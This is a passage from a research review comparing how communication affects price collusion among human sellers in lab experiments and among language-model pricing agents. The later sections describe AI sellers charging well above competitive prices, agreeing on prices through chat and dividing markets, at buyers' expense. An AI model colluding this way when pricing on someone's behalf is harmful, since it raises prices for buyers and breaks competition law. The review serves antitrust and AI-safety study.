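| Chat before period 1 | Free text | 98% | Rose sharply, fell until game 17, then recovered to 72% |
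| Chat before both periods | Free text, including after seeing period 1 prices | 100% | Rose sharply and stayed high |

The conditional menu is puzzling because it contains everything a cartel needs in theory. A seller could both propose the high price and threaten to charge the low price if the rival cheated. Sellers made threats in 24% of pairs with the menu, compared with 18% in the condition with chat before period 1. But 90% of the menu threats were to charge the medium price, whereas every explicit threat in the chat was to charge the low price. Sellers may have seen the medium price as the natural fallback because it had been the usual choice in period 2 of the silent games.

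The mild threats did not deter cheating. Among sellers who received a threat through the menu, 65% cheated on an agreement to charge the high price, compared with 56% of the others. Sellers stopped making threats, and collusion disappeared. To check whether the menu failed because sellers had only one chance to reach an agreement, Cooper and Kühn ran a follow-up that gave them several turns. Sellers agreed much more often but did not collude more.

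To find out what worked in the chats, two assistants coded every conversation without knowing the hypotheses. Cooper and Kühn then estimated how each kind of message before period 1 changed the probability of cheating on an agreement, holding other messages constant. In the condition with chat only before period 1, these were the clear effects:

| Message | Change in the probability of cheating |
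|---|---|
| Seller sent an explicit threat | −40 percentage points |
| Seller received an explicit threat | −26 percentage points |
| Seller sent a promise to be trustworthy | −19 percentage points |
| Seller received such a promise | No clear effect |

The effect of receiving a threat is the most informative figure, because the receiver did not choose the message. A seller who sends a threat or a promise may already have decided to keep the agreement, so the figures for senders don't show that writing the message changed anything. Promises had no clear effect on the people who read them. Appeals to mutual benefit, which were much more common, had no clear effect either.

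Payoffs explain much of this. A seller who expects either the harsh punishment or none loses by cheating only if the harsh one is more than 60% likely, since 234 − 90 × 0.6 = 180. Cheated sellers in this condition still chose the high price in period 2 about 45% of the time, so cheating was punished at all only 55% of the time and was profitable on average. But sellers who had sent or received an explicit threat, or had promised to be trustworthy, earned about 28 points less when they cheated than when they did not, and their cheating rate was 14%. All the others earned about 24 points more by cheating, and their rate was 36%.

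Threats can't explain why prices jumped as soon as chat began, because only four sellers received an explicit threat in the first two games with chat. Agreements explain part of the jump, since nearly all pairs reached one from the start. Threats became more common as sellers learned from being cheated, which fits the fall and recovery of collusion in this condition. Sellers could evidently start colluding without threats but had trouble sustaining it.

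### Talk after someone has cheated

Letting sellers talk again between the two periods should have destroyed collusion, because they could agree to call off the price war that punishes cheating. Here the harsh punishment leaves both sellers with 30 and forgiveness gives them 120, so a seller who expects to be forgiven expects to earn 234 by cheating.

Sellers forgave cheating, as the theory predicts. After one seller cheated, somebody proposed the high price for period 2 in 89% of conversations, and both sellers then charged it in 64% of those conversations. Punishment was weaker than in any other condition with messages, yet collusion was the highest and steadiest of all.

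Cooper and Kühn attribute this to scolding. Of the sellers who were cheated, 73% told the other person off, often in language the instructions had forbidden. One milder message was "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Most people may keep an agreement because they want to avoid such a message, even when breaking it would earn them more.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of Cooper and Kühn's 76 participants, the 56 who never received a reproach cheated on 2% of their agreements, while the 20 who did cheated on 49%. This comparison is partly circular, because people who rarely cheat rarely give anyone cause to reproach them. After being reproached, the 20 cheated slightly more often (52%), so the explanation depends on the idea that the other 56 behaved well because they feared reproach. A follow-up experiment gives this idea some support. When sellers could communicate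 between periods only by choosing prices from a menu, and so could not insult anyone, the extra round of messages made no difference.

It is doubtful that companies would react like this. Cooper and Kühn point out that managers may see breaking a secret deal with a competitor as part of the game, like bluffing in poker, and may care more about their colleagues than about an angry rival.

### Information about the past and plans for the future

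Competition authorities also worry about firms exchanging past sales figures. These figures are hard information, meaning the firms can verify them. Statements about future conduct are soft information, because nobody can check them when they are made. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that hard information should help a cartel a great deal, since members can punish cheating only if they can detect it.

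Freitag, Roux and Thöni, in *Communication and Market Sharing*, tested the effects of chat and of information about rivals' output with students in Hamburg. Each group had three sellers, who chose how much to produce in each of three markets, one of which was their home market. The price in a market was 74 minus the total output there, and each unit cost 2 to produce. After ten rounds, some groups got a single three-minute chat. Separately, some groups saw each rival's output after every round, while others saw only their rivals' combined output. The table gives average prices in the last ten rounds, when the competitive price was 20 and the price that maximized joint profit was 38.

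| | Rivals' combined output | Each rival's output |
|---|---|---|
| **No chat** | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| **One chat** | 33.8 | 34.1 |

One short conversation raised prices far more than ten rounds of detailed records. The small rise from 21.8 to 23.7 could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The evidence for it is stronger when Freitag and colleagues add a second set of groups with a fourth market, but it still narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059). Among groups that had the chat, records of individual output made no clear difference.

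Knowing who cheated may even weaken a cartel. If each of the three sellers keeps to its home market, each earns 36 × 36 = 1,296 per round. When one invades another's market, the sellers can start a general war in which everyone earns 972. If they know who the invader is, the victim can instead retaliate only in the invader's home market, so those two earn 1,152 each and the third seller is unharmed. Targeted retaliation is more believable because it costs the victim less, but it also costs the invader less, 144 per round instead of 324.

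This experiment only partly tests Stigler's argument. Even the groups without individual records saw total output in every market, so they always knew when someone had cheated, but not who. Awaya and Krishna model markets where cheating itself is hard to see, and sellers report their sales to expose secret price cuts. Records of past conduct could matter much more in such markets.

In one three-minute chat, a seller suggested that each of them produce 12 units in every market. Another said it would be easier for each to produce 36 units in their home market only, and the others agreed. Both plans yield the same profit, but the home-market plan is more tempting to break because a seller can enter two markets that each have only one other seller. To keep to it, sellers must put a weight of at least 2/3 on the next round, compared with 4/7 for the other plan. Sellers still preferred the simpler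 home-market plan, and it held up at least as well. When Freitag and colleagues gave three sellers only one market, leaving no territory to divide, the chat raised prices less and agreements decayed faster.

The price rise came from groups in which all three members explicitly accepted a plan. Prices barely rose in the 32% of groups that talked without reaching such an agreement.

Threats were rare in these chats. About 9% of the groups with three markets made one, although the coders often disagreed about what counted as a threat. This seems to conflict with Cooper and Kühn's finding that threats mattered most, probably because the punishment is less obvious in their game. If someone invades the home market of a seller in Hamburg, that seller can invade theirs in return, and everybody knows this without a warning. In Cooper and Kühn's game, the effective punishment requires both sellers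 to switch to a low price that neither would otherwise choose, so one of them has to explain it.

### Explicit plans and open refusals

*Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024) examined how explicit a conversation has to be to raise prices. Two sellers chose whole-number prices up to 10 for twenty rounds, and the one with the lower price made all the sales. The competitive price was 0 or 1, and the price that maximized joint profit was 10. After round 10, each seller said whether it wanted to chat about prices. In some treatments, a five-minute chat opened only if both said yes, and in others it opened regardless of their answers. The treatments also differed in whether sellers saw each other's answers. Cartels risked a fine, which also affects what sellers are willing to write.

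A clustering algorithm sorted the chats into two groups by their most common words. One group, which Andres and Bruttel call explicit, contained words such as "agreement", "equal" and "profit" along with specific prices. The other, indirect group had vaguer words such as "high", many smileys and no numbers. Across all treatments, the 39 pairs with explicit chats charged an average of about 8.4 in the second half, compared with about 6.2 for the 35 pairs with indirect chats and about 5.6 for the 73 pairs whose chat window stayed closed.

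Sellers chose how explicitly to write, so some of the difference probably reflects pairs that were already keen to collude. When Andres and Bruttel control for whether both sellers had wanted to chat and whether they could see each other's answers, explicit talk is still associated with a price 1.7 points higher (p = 0.04), while vague talk has no clear effect.

The experiment also tests a rule of European competition law under which a firm that attends a meeting about prices can escape liability if it publicly distances itself from what the others discuss. The table shows average prices in pairs where at least one seller had said no to the chat.

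| | Chat stayed closed | Chat opened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers not displayed** | 5.80 | 7.28 |
| **Answers displayed** | 5.54 | 5.24 |

Five minutes of chat raised prices when sellers did not see the refusal, even though at least one of them had not wanted to chat, but had no effect when the refusal was on the screen. Prices averaged 7.28 in the first case and 5.24 in the second, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Among pairs that explicitly discussed prices, the seven that had not seen the refusal averaged 9.14 and the five that had seen it averaged only 4.97, though these groups are very small.

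Showing sellers each other's answers seems to raise prices when both say yes. In treatments where the chat opened whatever the answers were, such pairs charged 8.84 if they saw the answers and 7.47 if they did not. The evidence for this difference is weaker, with groups of eight and nine pairs (p = 0.09). Sellers apparently read the answers as a sign of whether the other seller will cooperate, and a bad sign can undo an explicit agreement.

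The result supports the courts' rule, but the sellers in this experiment refused by clicking a button before any conversation took place. A firm that objects only after hearing the plan at a meeting already knows what its rivals intend to charge.

### Ranking the messages

The collusion index allows a rough comparison across these markets. The table below lists the price gain with each message over the same market without it. For Cooper and Kühn's game, it lists the share of high prices at the end instead.

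| Rank | Message | Effect among human sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free chat that continues after each round | +0.63 for equal pairs and +0.78 for unequal pairs; most stable in the two-period game |
| 2 | Free chat once, before play or halfway through | +0.67 with three sellers; 72% high prices |
| 3 | Menu of conditional proposals | 12% high prices and falling |
| 4 | Price announcement | +0.21 for equal pairs, +0.16 for unequal pairs, +0.03 for three sellers |
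| 5 | Records of each rival's past output | +0.11, possibly chance |
| 6 | Chat after a visible refusal | −0.03 |

The best-supported part of the ranking is the gap between free chat and everything below it, which appears within single experiments as well as across them. The order of the two kinds of chat depends on Cooper and Kühn's comparison, because the gains of 0.63 and 0.67 come from different markets. The menu ranks above the price announcement because it did slightly better than bare price proposals in the same game, but sellers stopped colluding under both. Chat ranks high because of explicit plans, so a conversation that never gets to numbers or to an agreement belongs near the bottom.

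### Message types among AI agents

Researchers have compared AI sellers that cannot communicate with ones that can message freely, for example in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Few experiments have tested more limited forms of communication. No published experiment appears to have tested AI sellers under silence, price announcements and free chat in one pricing market, given them a conditional menu, or displayed a refusal to talk before a chat.

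The closest test of message format uses simple games instead of markets. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of AI agents play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The agents either did not communicate, wrote to each other in ordinary English, or exchanged ten numbers of up to three digits with no assigned meaning. As a control, some agents received randomly generated numbers. The experiment covered 26,880 games with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, both well behind the current best.

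The agents tended to repeat values from the payoff table, and in single-round games their choices varied with the numbers they received from each other but not with the random ones. Whether messages made them more cooperative depended on the model. When the prompt told at least one agent to be selfish, messages tended to reduce cooperation. An earlier version, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), reported that cooperation was often lower in repeated games than in single rounds. A cartel needs the reverse, though the agents in the later version knew the game would end after ten rounds, which weakens any threat.

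A meaningless string of numbers is also harder to use than a price announcement, which every seller understands. Even one word can be enough for agents to cooperate if its meaning is clear. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used a stag hunt, in which all the players do best if everyone hunts the stag, but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing. Agents built on four different models never all hunted the stag when they couldn't send messages. When each could send a single word, they quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

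This does not contradict the failure of price announcements among three and four human sellers, because players in a stag hunt, like friends arranging where to meet, have no reason to lie, while a seller who announces 102 may be planning to charge 101. The result shows that AI agents can coordinate with very limited communication when they want the same thing, but it is little evidence about whether they could sustain a cartel that way.

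Two other studies involve narrow channels, but neither tests collusion. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reran bargaining between AI buyers and suppliers with numerical offers only. Better-instructed agents still reached a deal 96.4% of the time, and models from different companies kept their characteristic ways of dividing the gains. These offers become binding once accepted, so they are not cheap talk. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a test in which AI sellers make non-binding announcements about whether they will deceive buyers. Theory predicts that the other sellers will ignore the announcements, so any response would come from the models' own tendencies rather than the incentives.

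The closest evidence on hard information comes from AI sellers that could not message each other. *How language model agents reshape price competition* found that some set-ups led to prices near the monopoly level and others to the competitive price. In the competitive set-ups, sellers saw both their rivals' prices and summaries of past prices, which seems to have made high prices harder to coordinate. This runs against Stigler's argument, but either feature could be responsible because they appeared together.

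Threats from AI agents may also be less credible than threats from people. Cooper and Kühn's students had reason to take a threat seriously, since cheating after one cost them money on average. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) forced one AI agent in a market to undercut or trade more aggressively for a single round and checked whether its rival punished it. The agents also wrote notes to themselves, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. This suggests that a threat from such an agent could be empty, although the notes were private and not messages to a rival.

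## Prices among AI sellers that cannot talk

AI sellers often charge well above the competitive price without exchanging any messages. The gap depends on the model, its instructions and the number of sellers, so there is no single baseline for measuring the effect of communication.

### Two sellers

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in the two-seller market where the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is 1.93. They picked GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. It found that price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes.

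Two GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 rounds, in 21 runs with each of two prompts. Under the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Under the prompt that stressed profit, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.93, and the sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist. Although only one prompt mentioned undercutting, agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more.

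Sellers who care less about the future should find collusion harder to sustain, so Fish and colleagues also told the agents that profit now is always better than profit later. This barely changed the average price, which was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the otherwise similar undercutting prompt.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 (0.70 on the price index), but the average profit was only 27.2 per seller (0.43 on the profit index). Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each, so the GPT-5.2 agents must have often charged different prices from each other, or set prices above the joint-profit level in some runs.

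### Why silent agents rarely undercut

The agents' notes suggest that they keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mention a price war, but 221 of those are about avoiding one. About 60% of the 221 come from agents with the more collusive prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose its price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. So the notes do affect prices, but each shift is only about 4% of the monopolist's markup over cost.

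The agents barely punished price cuts, so their rivals had little reason to fear a price war. Under the more collusive prompt, when a rival charged 0.10 less in one round, an agent charged only about 0.01 less in the next. If the rival kept its price down, the agent's cut would eventually reach about 0.02. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 32.7 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.60 and the other eventually drifts down to 1.76, the first earns 34.7. On these averages, undercutting would have raised a seller's profit even in the long run, though the agents might have reacted more strongly to a sudden deep cut than to the ordinary price changes behind these figures.

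Fish and colleagues also paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the undercutting prompt. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. High prices among silent agents therefore seem to persist partly because no agent tries a profitable price cut. This is weak evidence of collusion under Harrington's definition, which requires rewards and punishments, but buyers pay the high price whether or not it counts as collusion.

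### From two sellers to five

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same market with two to five sellers. The agents ran on a freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers instructed each agent to value profit in each round 5% less than profit in the round before. They ran each market ten times. Each run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

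Keppo and colleagues report how far each price was above 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. As sellers are added, the competitive price falls and the joint-profit price rises, so the last three columns use benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise over 1.47 | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Price index |
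|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Collusion weakens beyond three sellers, but much less than the reported percentages suggest. Four sellers charged 23% more than the competitive price for four sellers, about the same markup as with two. With five sellers, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed. But the five sellers' price was still 15% above the competitive level. That figure is based on the average of the lowest price in the final round, so most of the five charged more.

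Three sellers reached exactly 2.00, the price that maximises their joint profit. This may have been luck, since 2.00 is a round number that agents could easily settle on without knowing what maximises their profit.

Human sellers who cannot talk are much worse at keeping prices high. Groups of three students in Harrington and colleagues' experiment, and groups of four in Fonseca and Normann's, sold at close to the competitive price. These students sold identical goods, so a small price cut could win many more customers than it would in Keppo and colleagues' market, where the products differ. None of these experiments put people and AI agents in the same market.

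Product differences can't be the whole explanation, though. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tested pairs of AI agents in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents kept prices high when they saw every past price, including their rival's, and chose one price each round. Other agents saw only summaries and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities that a program used to draw their prices. Their prices moved towards the competitive level, and failed attempts at a high price made them shift towards lower ones. The baseline without communication therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

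### Sellers with different goals, information or software

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo and colleagues changed one seller in their two-seller market and compared the result with that of two identical patient agents.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| One patient agent, one told to value only the current round | 1.62 | 0.32 |
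| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| One agent with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 0.67 |

Q-learning is the older trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues studied. The Q-learning programs kept changing their prices and did not follow the AI agent when it kept its price high, so the pair's prices never settled. Those two rows again have the lowest prices in the final round.

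The difference in model size had almost no effect on the price, but the pair took more than twice as long to settle. In one run that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the larger model held a fairly steady high price early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to stay near it.

They repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, and found that differences between sellers lowered its prices too. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, a patient and an impatient one 2.00, and a pair with unequal data 2.09. All three prices are above the joint-profit price of 1.93, so the differences also made collusion more profitable. If both sellers charged the average price, the profit index would be about 0.14 for the identical pair, 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data.

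### Markets that mix models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in a four-seller version of the market. The agents ran on the cheapest current models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, all set to do as little reasoning as possible. They had the same goal and information, and saw the last 20 rounds. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05.

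| Models in the market | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

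Pricing depends heavily on the model. Claude agents usually settled on a common price within 15 rounds and kept it. GPT agents' prices drifted for all 200 rounds, mostly to levels so high that many buyers left the market. This is why GPT agents have a negative profit index despite charging the highest price.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Gemini and Claude earned higher profits together than either did in a single-model market. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market (p = 0.02), but the evidence for any particular pair of models is weak after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

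Lee traces the pattern to the agents' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, and after that both models almost stopped changing them. Gemini's prices started highest and were still highest when they stopped falling, so markets with Gemini agents tended to end up at higher prices. GPT never stopped adjusting its prices, and two GPT agents were enough to keep most markets from settling.

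The sellers who kept prices high did not earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. After round 30, a Gemini agent that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent did so 18% of the time. This fits the weak punishment in Fish and colleagues' experiment. If all four sellers charge the joint-profit price, one can raise its profit by about 70% by dropping to 1.50 while the others stay at that price, so the agents gave up a lot of profit by not cutting prices.

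Keppo and colleagues recommend using a variety of algorithms to protect against collusion, while Lee finds that variety alone does not protect buyers. The two experiments tested different kinds of variety. Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different goals or information, or replaced a language model with another kind of program, while Lee changed only the language model. In Keppo and colleagues' closest test to Lee's, they paired models of different sizes and prices stayed high, which is consistent with Lee's results. Their pairs with Q-learning programs resemble Lee's markets with GPT, where one kind of seller never settles and the others keep reacting to it.

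Evidence from another market also supports Lee's conclusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two AI sellers chose quantities, and pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using models from different companies therefore seems to give buyers little protection. Differences in sellers' goals or information may help buyers more, though the GPT-5-mini results show that these differences can also bring sellers closer to their most profitable price.

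Silent agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two agents both sold two products, but each came to concentrate on one. According to Lee, each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. As with Jain and Kiran's experiment, ordinary specialisation could produce the same pattern.

### Sellers that share one model

Identical agents have an advantage over human sellers because they can start at a common price without agreeing on it. Four Gemini agents, for example, all open at 3.00. But in 4 of 20 runs, they stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit, while describing the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

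Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, describe another way a shared model could raise prices. In their theoretical analysis, two sellers take pricing advice from the same language model, and its developer periodically retrains it on the results. The language model has some tendency to recommend a high price, and its "output fidelity" is how closely its recommendations follow that tendency.

When fidelity is high, both sellers usually get the same advice. If both charge the high price, both do well, and retraining makes the software more likely to recommend that price again. When fidelity is low, the sellers more often get different advice, and the one with the lower price can take sales from the other. Cao and Hu prove that the market always ends up competitive below a critical level of fidelity, but high prices can last above it. Businesses generally want consistent answers from their software,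 but the settings that make answers consistent also raise fidelity.

The pricing experiments do not test this mechanism, since nobody retrained the models on the market results. Fish and colleagues made sure that the developers could not train on the agents' queries. If Cao and Hu are right, sellers could reach high prices over months of retraining even if their agents compete at first.

### How much room silence leaves for talk

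A profit index can't exceed 1, so letting agents talk can raise it by at most the gap between 1 and its value when they can't talk. In Lee's markets, that gap is 0.08 for two Gemini and two Claude agents, 0.21 for four Claude agents, 0.76 for four DeepSeek agents and 0.98 for one agent of each model.

The effect of talk is therefore easiest to find where silent agents fail to collude, but it also depends on why they fail. Five similar agents that can't settle on a price seem to lack a common plan, which chat gave the human groups. An agent that can't see its rival's prices might learn them through messages, though the rival could lie. Talk should do less for an agent told to value only the current round, because it gains nothing from keeping an agreement. It should do nothing for a Q-learning program that can't read. All the agents in these markets were silent, so these are predictions from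 the human experiments and theory.

Talk could also lower prices and still be collusive. Lee's four GPT agents charged 2.62 on average, and buyers in the all-Gemini markets were worse off than under a monopolist. If such agents used a chat window to agree on 2.05, they would earn more and buyers would pay less. The effect of talk on price would then be negative, even though the agents had formed a successful cartel.

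## Prices among AI sellers that can talk

AI sellers that can message each other usually try to coordinate, but their prices do not always rise. Chat raised prices in the first experiments with GPT-4 and lowered them in a 2026 test of two other models. In an auction market, chat raised asking prices, but sellers that could talk earned less than those that could not. Most of these experiments are small, and the one that covered the most models had no version without chat for comparison.

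### The GPT-4 duopolies

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, ran one of the first comparisons, with two GPT-4 agents selling similar products. Each unit cost 2 to make. A seller that charged p₁ while its rival charged p₂ sold 1,400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂ units, so the competitive price was 6 and the price that maximized joint profit was 8. The agents saw the last 20 rounds in detail and averages for up to 400 rounds. Their prompt encouraged them to actively explore different prices.

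Silent agents settled at prices of around 7, halfway between the two benchmarks. Agents with chat could talk up to three times before choosing their prices. Within 20 rounds they were discussing pricing strategy, and they often announced a price change before making it. After about 1,000 rounds they charged close to 8, so chat added about 0.5 to the price index.

Sellers gained much less from this than buyers lost. When both sellers charge p, each earns (p − 2)(1,400 − 100p), which is 3,200 at the competitive price, 3,500 at 7 and 3,600 at 8. Silent agents, charging 7, already earned three quarters of the extra profit available above the competitive level. Moving from 7 to 8 raised each seller's profit by about 3%, while buyers paid 14% more per unit.

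Han and colleagues also report that stable collusion formed within 50 rounds when sellers could chat and took over 300 when they couldn't. They count a pair as colluding once its prices stay fairly steady between 6 and 8 for 100 rounds, so even a pair that settled at 6.20 would qualify. Chat could therefore help sellers settle on a price sooner without changing what that price is.

All of this comes from a single full run with chat. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with the same version of GPT-4 and five runs per condition. In all five, prices were about 7 without chat and close to 8 with it. The repetition is not independent, since Han, Wu and Xiao also took part in it. When agents using GPT-3.5, an older model, could chat, their prices moved around without settling.

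The conversations suggest how chat raised prices. In round 20 of one run, a seller proposed trying different prices "while maintaining a reasonable price difference", and the other agreed. In later agreements, the sellers named an exact price instead of a range, and prices then fluctuated less. The researchers also reran one run with chat from round 400 onwards, this time with chat turned off. Prices then settled between 7 and 8, while in the original run they kept climbing towards 8. Both versions had the same history up to round 400, so chat seems to have caused the final rise, although this is also evidence from only one run.

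### The same market with Gemini and Sabiá-3

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) used the same market to test two models from late 2024: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI. Both work at Brazil's competition authority. They prompted Gemini in English and Portuguese, and Sabiá-3 in Portuguese.

The table compares silent and talking pairs of sellers, all of which were prompted to explore prices actively. It shows each seller's median price and the average profit per seller per round. When both sellers charge the competitive price of 6, each earns 3,200.

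| Model and language | Prices without chat | Prices with chat | Profit without chat | Profit with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 3,371 | 3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 3,557 | 2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 3,311 | 3,099 |

The pair's average price and profit fell in all three cases when the sellers could chat. The price index fell from 0.65 to 0.40 for Gemini in English, from 0.98 to 0.56 for Sabiá-3, and from 1.15 to −0.40 for Gemini in Portuguese. Every pair that could talk earned less than it would have by charging 6 throughout.

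A slow start explains part of the fall. Pairs with chat took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive price, and the medians include those rounds. But both Portuguese Gemini sellers had a median below 6, so each charged less than the competitive price in at least half of the rounds.

The English-speaking Gemini agents kept bringing up collusion and then backing away from it. In round 17, one asked whether the other had considered it, and the two agreed to raise prices by 0.05 to 0.10 at a time. By round 119, one wrote that "explicit collusion is off the table". Neves and Bussmann think this caution slowed the agents down. The small steps cannot fully explain the delay, because a pair that kept to them would raise prices from 6 to 8 in 20 to 40 rounds.

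Chat did help the Sabiá-3 agents charge similar prices. Without it, one seller charged 8.90, above the joint-profit price, and earned half as much as its rival. The two sellers' prices and earnings were about equal when they could chat. Chat can evidently make two sellers' prices similar without making them profitable.

Neves and Bussmann mostly compare the talking agents with a different silent group, whose prompts did not encourage exploration. This comparison changes both the chat and the instruction, so it can't isolate the effect of chat. Gemini agents in that silent group had medians of 6.80 and 6.20 in English, which would make chat appear to raise prices slightly.

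Each row of the table uses one run per condition, which the researchers chose as representative. Prices can vary a lot between runs, so the fall may partly be chance. The results still show that the rise with GPT-4 does not necessarily occur with other models, even in an identical market.

### An auction in which buyers can refuse

In these duopolies, a formula replaces the buyers, so nobody can hold out for a better price. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues added AI buyers that could hold out. Five sellers and five buyers traded an unnamed heavy metal for 30 rounds. In the communication experiment, all ten ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

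Each lot of metal cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. In every round, each seller could ask a price for one lot and each buyer could bid for one. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded midway between the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. For example, a bid of 94 and an ask of 92 led to a trade at 93. Because the first offers can affect a whole session, the researchers drew them at random, from 95 to 100 for sellers and from 80 to 85 for buyers.

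The researchers ran ten sessions with chat and ten without. In sessions with chat, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round.

When sellers could chat, their average asking price stayed above 90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Without chat, sellers stopped asking for more than 90 after the first ten rounds.

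A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, also read each seller's private reasoning and rated it from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). Sellers with chat got higher ratings. The model did not see the messages, but sellers are likely to mention rivals' messages in their reasoning, so the ratings may partly reflect the presence of a chat channel. When Agrawal and colleagues had the model rate the same reasoning ten times, it gave almost the same ratings, but this does not show that the ratings are accurate.

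The effect on completed trades is less certain. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row is an estimate explained below.

| | With chat | Without chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trade price | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | 450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | 612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |
| Lots sold, out of 150 | about 43 | about 79 |

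Both pairs of intervals overlap, though that alone does not rule out a real difference. By a rough calculation from the intervals, the price difference is just short of the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.06) and the profit difference is well short of it (p ≈ 0.25). Even with chat, the average price was barely above 90.

### How sellers can charge more and earn less

Sellers with chat could get a higher price and still earn less because they sold fewer lots. Each lot earns the trade price minus 80, so dividing total profit by this margin estimates the number of lots sold. This gives about 43 lots with chat (450.60 / 10.52) and about 79 without it (612.82 / 7.71). The counts are approximate because the published prices are averages over rounds, not over lots.

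At a price of 90.52, the sellers with chat would have needed to sell 58 lots to match the silent sellers' profit. The sellers with chat encouraged each other to be patient and keep their asks high. In the first round of one session, a seller suggested that buyers "may move up if we don't undercut each other too quickly". But the buyers were also trying to make a profit and often refused.

Buyers lost far more than the difference in price alone would account for. A buyer gains 100 minus the trade price on each lot. By the same estimates, buyers gained about 980 in total without chat and 410 with it. The combined gains of buyers and sellers fell by nearly half, from about 1,590 to 860. Most of the harm came from trades that never happened, which an average trade price doesn't count.

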